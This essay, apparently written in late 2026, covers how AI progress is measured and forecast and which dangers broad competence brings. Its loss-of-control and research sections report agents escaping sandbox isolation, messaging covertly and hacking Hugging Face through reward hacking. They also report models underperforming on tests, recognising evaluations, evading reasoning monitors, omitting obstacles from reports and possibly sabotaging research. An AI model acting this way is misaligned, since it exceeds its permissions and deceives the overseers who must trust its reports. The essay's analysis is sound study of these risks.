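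In one trial, he asked the model to launch a business that would need twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a service that tells equipment sellers about public projects before they go out to tender. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. In another trial, it wrote a research paper on company registration fees that was, at first reading, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long and not publishable, because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. When the model rebuilt a literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website, the first version was accurate but joyless, a flaw the model didn't detect.

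Mollick thinks the unevenness is no longer about simple errors. Kelly and colleagues found many simple errors in the same month, but only by searching for questions that models get wrong, so both can be right. Mollick chose the tasks, steered the model when it went wrong and graded the results himself. His method is suited to judging how useful AI is to a skilled person who supervises it, which is how many people use it, but it can't establish how often the model would succeed without him.

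Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, judged AI more strictly with their Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks from more than 50 industries. Popular models scored below 25%, according to The College Fix's *Far from human-level*. The researchers granted that agents can solve a meaningful share of professional tasks, but called them far from human-level on the hardest, which demand deep expertise and dependable work over a long period. Those results date from July 2026, before the latest models. They also describe the most difficult professional work, and a typical professional might well fail the hardest tasks outside their own speciality.

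Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, applied a loose standard when he declared that AGI had arrived with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to Latent Space. His company sells that model, and the tests give his claim little support if AGI means doing people's work without supervision. Mollick's "almost" fits the evidence better, under his own narrow definition. The 2023 sentence about human-competitive performance at general tasks is now true of many well-specified deliverables in text, numbers and code, if somebody reviews them. It is still false of most complete freelance projects and of work held to the standard Epoch AI expects from its staff.

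The 2026 argument depends on automated AI research, so the contrast between the models' engineering ability and their research judgment matters more than their average result. After heavy use, Latent Space judged GPT-6 Astra to be one of a new class of models fully capable of an AI engineer's work. Epoch's tests also covered choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results. On those tasks, the models reused existing ideas and, in one case, mistook a setting they had got wrong for a discovery.

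## Estimating how soon broader competence will arrive

Coding tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this pattern to build the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure puts a quick bug fix and a week-long project on one scale, so forecasters can draw a single trend through models released years apart.

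### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

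P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h.

An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it works alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Nor does the model have an even chance on every eight-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

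The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The pace has picked up. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period but 130.8 days, a little over four months, from 2023 on. METR published another update in November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

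The newest values are always the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to establish the upper end. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. The longer tasks should help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

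### From a working day to a working month

People often use the trend to estimate when models will handle a month of human work, or about 167 hours, the figure in Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025). Getting there from eight hours takes log2(167/8), or 4.4 doublings.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At seven months each | At four months each |
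|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 31 months | 18 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 14 months | 8 months |

The best models passed eight hours around the start of 2026, so the faster trend reaches a working month in mid-2027 and the slower one in the second half of 2028. The faster trend also gives mid-2027 when projected from GPT-6 Astra's working week.

The doubling time matters more here than the exact starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The trend could still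 be distorted if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

### What the horizon leaves out

A model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and few employers would accept that failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a gap of 3.4 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so if they double every four months, 80% success at a given task length would arrive about 14 months after 50% success.

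That gap is larger than a constant failure rate would produce. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent with the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task. Such an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, whereas Opus 4.5's was less than a tenth. Opus 4.5 evidently fails at some short tasks even though it can do much longer ones.

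METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people METR times start with about as much context as a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that almost none of the tasks involve a penalty for mistakes or require dealing with anyone else, and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace office workers. That goes too far, because successive models have ranked consistently on the same tasks for years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of 228 of the tasks, found that human time is a good overall guide to their difficulty for AI, although the relationship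 is nonlinear for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Witkin's criticism about messy work has better support. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Outside software, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. With a 100-fold difference, a month-long horizon in software could coincide with a horizon of an hour or two in another field. That gap is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years of growth at the faster rate. For the November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations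 useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A wider index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which spans many benchmarks, depends less on software than METR's measure does. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, dates the change to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both analyses show that progress sped up in 2024, around when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

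In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous high of 169. A line that starts at o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year reaches about 167 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is roughly six months ahead of trend. One model can't establish a new slope, particularly when the margin of error on a score is often two or three points.

The index has no natural unit, so a gain of 14 points a year means little on its own. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure since 2023. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because forecasters derived the rule by comparing the same models on both scales.

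### How feedback could change the trend

All these projections assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same strength. Automated AI research could make that assumption false. Suppose the next generation of models takes 6 months to develop, and research becomes 20% faster with each generation. The intervals shrink from 6 months to 5, then 4.2, then 3.5, and in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into three years. But if each generation also needs 20% more research than the last, because developers have already found the easy improvements, every generation takes 6 months. Development speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

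AI's help with research tasks is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates in October varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

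Naam points out that these results are far below the benchmark trend. He estimates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, while projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. He adds that OpenAI's figure has been growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted. A fit of METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages, using three and six hours as typical task lengths, suggests why both sides can find support in the same data. The 50% horizon rises from just under an hour in March to well over two hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. Two points give only a crude curve, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents different kinds of task as the agents improved. Still, the figures are consistent with agents that now sometimes succeed at long tasks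 but remain unreliable on short ones.

Completing tasks is also different from finding improvements, which METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (July 2026), people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Contestants had already cut training time from 45 minutes to under two, so few easy gains remained. This is often true of frontier research too, though newer models may do better.

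### Has research actually sped up?

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from Anthropic's internal data, which the company let METR examine for 11 weeks. METR published its findings on 5 November. Its central estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

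Outsiders cannot check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. The doubling of pace is therefore better supported than the claim that AI caused most of it.

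Staff at Anthropic rated the effect far higher. In informal polls, users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the reports were accurate, the company as a whole might be only twice as fast. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would take half the time. Experiments also have to wait for chips, however fast someone writes the code.

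We can't tell from OpenAI's and Google's task figures whether research has sped up at those companies too. OpenAI's success rates measure how many tasks were completed, not how fast its models improve. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, but as Naam notes, it covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts based on these trends differ by a decade or more. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. Thomas Kwa built a simple eight-parameter model that METR published in February. Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, gave his estimate to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July. The largest survey of researchers is older. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

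| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Kwa | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and has at least doubled the pace of science | 50% by 2038 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

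Such dates answer different questions. Todd's event could happen years before Ord's, so they disagree by less than the 11 years between their dates. Wording alone can change an answer by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, though a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

Another error is to treat a median as an arrival date. Ord's median of 2038 means he gives even odds to an earlier arrival, and he told Wiblin he couldn't rule out nine months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that target is evidence of the company's plans and perhaps its confidence, not an estimate of probability. Several forecasts that agree may all rest on METR's chart and so share its faults. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading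 It* complained in 2025 that people read the chart as showing that AI would be capable of replacing most workers within five years, when Kwa and colleagues had projected only that AI would automate many month-long software tasks.

Recent forecasts of measured progress have tended to be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that software predictions made on 14 January felt much too conservative by February. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Researchers' median forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

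Forecasts about real work have instead been too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, projected that models would by now complete tasks that take several months. Naam estimates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks they complete inside the companies at 80% success. Yet thezvi considers Anthropic's speed-up several months ahead of the same scenario. A forecaster can evidently be right about the pace of research and far too optimistic about dependable work, so a good record on one is little reason to trust a forecast of the other.

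The evidence supports a wide range of dates. Unless the trend breaks, AI systems will likely have a 50% success rate on well-specified software tasks that take a person a month by 2027 or 2028. Dependable performance across most office work should take longer, possibly much longer, and nobody has measured a trend for research judgment. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Nothing published since has ruled out any of these, though METR's findings make dramatic acceleration more credible than it was in February.

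### The timing problem

Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to act on such evidence in time. The company had committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put its models below that threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR later judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's best estimate for October was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range extending well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the assessment team, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

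Here the company had full access to its own data, and outside experts had access to much of it for 11 weeks, yet neither could say with confidence whether the threshold had already been crossed. Governments see far less of this data. If research does accelerate, a plan that waits until the threshold is clearly near before building the means to slow down would therefore start too late.

Rules written too soon can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is milder for preparation than for restraint. Better reporting from companies, and inspectors able to understand it, would be useful even if automated research falls short of expectations, whereas an unnecessary halt would delay real benefits. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*,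 are unsure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want governments to prepare now because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible to implement without preparation.

Preparation also takes time. If a government needs 18 months to pass a law, hire inspectors and test their methods, and horizons double every four months, the models they inspect will have horizons more than twenty times as long as those of the models that prompted the law.

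## Judging what makes broad competence dangerous

A model that can finish a month of human work is more useful than one that can finish only a day's, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. Danger depends on what the model tends to do and what people allow it to do, as well as on how long a task it can finish. A developer could make a model far more dangerous without making it more capable, by weakening its refusals or giving it the password to a hospital's computers.

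*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, and its propensities as what it tends to do in real use, with ordinary prompts and safety mechanisms in place. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access from permissions. Access means the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, including any that nobody meant to give it. Permissions are the actions someone has authorised it to take.

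Propensities are harder to test than capabilities, because the tester has to assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use. A low score on a dangerous skill can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it held back.

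Broad competence could lead to harm by at least four routes: job losses, misuse, loss of control, and AI research that moves too fast for anyone to oversee. A model's propensities matter little when an employer uses it instead of hiring someone. A criminal who misuses a model supplies the bad intent, so safety depends on the model's refusals and on who can use it. In a loss of control, the harmful behaviour comes from the model itself.

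### Job losses

Five days before the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, posted *GPTs are GPTs*. The title puns on OpenAI's model names and the economists' abbreviation for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% at least half. These figures measure how much work could be done faster, though they were widely misread as forecasts of unemployment. Eloundou and her colleagues gave no dates for adoption, and a worker who finishes a task in half the time may become redundant or more valuable.

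A model's broad competence could make it harder for people displaced by automation to find other work. When a machine does one job well, the people it displaces can move into similar jobs. If one model can do parts of accounting, translation, customer service and programming, demand for many of those similar jobs falls too, and workers have fewer safe jobs to retrain for.

American payroll data show something similar among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less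 exposed group (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed group, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no displacement across the economy as a whole.

The details are reasonably consistent with an effect of AI. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and in work that relies on textbook knowledge. Language models learn from text, so they should compete most directly with recent graduates, whose knowledge also comes largely from text.

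The cause of the gap is still in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford had published only their earlier results. The Stanford group has since presented evidence against some of the rival explanations. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But they also report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

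A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC found a similar pattern by age. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap was 20.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 among workers over 50. Departures of young people from exposed jobs also fell. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that firms using AI intensively had no statistically significant fall in total employment compared with other firms. The researchers measured how intensively firms used AI only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they could not test whether adoption came before the gap.

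Canadian data suggest otherwise. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in jobs with low exposure to AI, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% before ChatGPT's release to 3.3% in 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study at Statistics Canada, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

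The three countries' results may conflict less than they seem to. Statistics Canada's age band includes teenagers in casual work, which could hide a problem confined to recent graduates, and the studies classify occupations by exposure in different ways. AI has plausibly made it harder to start a career in some office occupations, but nobody has shown this conclusively, and there is no sign yet of mass unemployment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because AI can both replace workers and raise demand for them, and firms have so far adopted it only modestly. There could also be a slower harm that headcounts don't show. Firms that train few beginners now will have fewer people in ten years with the experience to be promoted or to check a model's work.

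### Misuse

A general-purpose model could help a criminal or terrorist by replacing the specialists that an attack would otherwise need. One model can explain the science, write the software, draft the deceptive emails and plan the purchases, so a single person could attempt an attack that used to take a team. The model could remove the main obstacle if that obstacle is a lack of knowledge, but it may not if the attack depends on manual skill and practice.

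Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this for biology in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%).

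This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. With so few successes in either group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

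The participants' experience suggests why scores on written biology tests had raised expectations too high. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact genetic sequences or materials, and novices could rarely tell. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to rate the models as less helpful, while members of the internet group increasingly believed that a model would have helped them. People with laboratory training might do better because they could spot the errors, but the trial didn't test them, nor did it test any model released in the 18 months since.

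OpenAI nevertheless treats its newest models as dangerous in biology. The company grades risky capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework*. In the 2025 edition, a capability reached the High threshold if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, High meant that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Hong and Kleinman's team did not find such help in older models, but that result is compatible with OpenAI's position. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. A company can therefore treat a model as having crossed a threshold of this kind without proof that the model is dangerous.

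Outside testers also disagree about the newest models. thezvi reviewed OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated High in biology. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biological ability, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and performed below its ability. That would explain the conflicting results, but so would differences in what the tests measure.

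The evidence of capability is much stronger in cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold. According to thezvi, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, placed Astra at the frontier for cyber ability, although the security company Irregular found no improvement on GPT-6 Astra. Even if Irregular is right, the models' cyber ability is already very high. Hacking also requires no laboratory work, so tests can measure it more directly. A model that breaks into real software during a test has done what an attacker would do, whereas a written biology exam is a poor substitute for growing cells.

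How much harm a capable model can cause also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI sells the GPT-6.2 models to the public, but only a small group of approved security specialists may use Astra with fewer refusals on cyberattacks. Testers at the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Restrictions also do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them.

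Defenders benefit too, because they can use the same skill that attackers use to find flaws and fix them instead. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" after OpenAI's models attacked his company. Hugging Face's business is sharing AI openly, but his point holds for organisations that can repair their systems quickly. It holds less well for a small hospital or a bank with decades-old software, which may learn of a flaw long before it can install the fix, or for biology, which has no quick equivalent of a software update.

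### Loss of control

Losing control of AI means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely hard or impossible. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities a system would probably need: making and adjusting long plans, deceiving people, inferring what they believe, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight, persuading, and keeping copies of itself running. It would have to combine several of these over a long period in the real world. Breadth matters more for this danger than for misuse, because in misuse a person can supply the skills the system lacks.

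In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that such a combination was beyond existing systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models could plausibly start a small one but could not make it robust against serious efforts to stop it. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

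Something close to that happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had isolated them from the internet and relaxed their usual safeguards to see their full ability. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts, the agents, without any human directing them to, got around the isolation, exchanged messages through channels they were not supposed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

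The agents were trying to pass a test, and the harm was a by-product. OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause. In reward hacking, a model earns its score in a way its trainers did not intend, and here the agents looked for the answers. They also hardly ever gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also identified the unauthorised communication itself and the agents' habit of adopting one another's goals as causes. Many agents already had a sufficient answer but continued the attack because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

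Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised but continued anyway, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the behaviour. Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough, because training had rewarded persistence and shortcuts more reliably than stopping. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

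The incident was also a failure of human oversight. A team inside OpenAI had noticed some of the behaviour weeks earlier, but the leaders who later responded to a related security problem did not grasp its significance. The company's monitoring eventually raised an alarm, and staff began stopping the tests. Bengio and colleagues attribute to some sceptics the view that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. This incident counts against that view, since OpenAI had more reason and more resources to watch these models than almost any customer would.

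There are good reasons not to call the incident a full loss of control. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards and told the agents to hack. It stopped them once it understood what was happening, and it reported no effect on customer data. There is also no evidence that the agents wanted to escape or gain power for its own sake, although OpenAI says some began collecting access and passwords for the group rather than for their own task. This matters because access is useful for almost any goal, so a system can come to seek it without anyone training it to want power.

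OpenAI's incident was the most serious known case, but Amodei says milder ones occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both deception and action beyond the agent's assigned scope. These cases show that the behaviour happens outside one company's tests, but not how often, because nobody knows how many millions of tasks agents completed without trouble.

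Gray Swan tried to measure how often AI agents cheat, and in December 2026 it published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could do so. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even the lowest rate can matter at scale. If a company ran a thousand agents and each had ten chances a day to cheat, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 dishonest actions a day.

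The lowest score belongs to the company whose models had attacked Hugging Face five months earlier, which suggests that developers can reduce this propensity quickly when they try. According to CyberScoop, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability and probably came from how developers had trained it. If so, greater competence does not by itself make models less trustworthy, though each lapse by a more competent model can do more damage.

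A more troubling explanation for Astra's score is that the model recognises tests. thezvi notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This does not prove that Astra behaved better for Gray Swan than it would elsewhere, but it makes a low cheating rate less reassuring than it would have been for an earlier model that could not tell when it was being tested.

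### AI research that outruns oversight

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 edition of the company's framework defined that threshold as a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. To reach Critical, a model would have to be a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth and sustain that pace for months. OpenAI does not rate Astra Critical, so the High rating is evidence that it is a very good assistant, not that it can improve itself without people.

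OpenAI's tests for this capability cover engineering work with clear results. A model has to find the fault in failed experiments, speed up calculations on a chip, train a small language model faster, improve an existing model on a given task, and compete with human solutions to data problems. thezvi doubts that these tests alone give a full picture but thinks they are enough when combined with experience from internal use. The tests leave out most of what Epoch AI found models to be bad at, such as deciding which question is worth asking.

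Faster research becomes dangerous when people can't review it fast enough. Suppose a laboratory's staff can review 100 experiments a week, and AI raises the number of experiments from 200 to 1,000. The share that people review then falls from half to a tenth. The laboratory can automate the reviews, but then it needs a reason to trust the reviewing model, which may miss the same errors as the model it reviews.

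OpenAI's safety report, as thezvi quotes it, describes how a model might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, introduce weaknesses into research software, or give a misleading account of an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but developers would rely on it when they build and check the next model. The damage would appear one or more generations later, when it would be hard to trace.

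This could happen without sabotage. Epoch AI's graders caught GPT-6 Astra presenting its own faulty setting as a discovery, and a laboratory that missed such an error could build it into a safety test. There is no public evidence that a released model has deliberately corrupted its developer's research. The danger is plausible because the conditions for it exist separately: agents already do a large share of the work, they sometimes report it inaccurately, and METR has found that research is speeding up at one leading company.

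Pressure from rivals makes the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to influence how soon developers give AI systems responsibility for AI research and how much they spend on safeguards. Automated research can also help with safety, since models can look for deception or test other models. Whether oversight falls behind therefore depends partly on how a company divides its automated labour between safety and other research, which outsiders can rarely see.

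### Which dangers need breadth

The four routes differ a good deal in how much broad competence they require, although people often speak as if every danger grew with it.

| Route | Could a narrow system cause the harm? | Need for general competence |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Yes, in one occupation at a time | High for simultaneous losses across many occupations |
| Misuse | Yes: a tool that only finds software flaws, or only designs toxic molecules | Low for an expert attacker, higher for a novice |
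| Loss of control | Limited accidents, such as a trading program that runs wild | High for a system that resists efforts to stop it |
| Research outrunning oversight | Yes: a system that is good only at AI engineering | Low for the researcher, though its products may be very broad |

A score that averages many subjects is therefore a poor indicator of misuse risk. A model could become much better at hacking while its overall score barely changed, or better at accounting and translation without adding to the danger from viruses. Tests of specific capabilities are more useful, even though developers set most of the thresholds and judge their own models against them.

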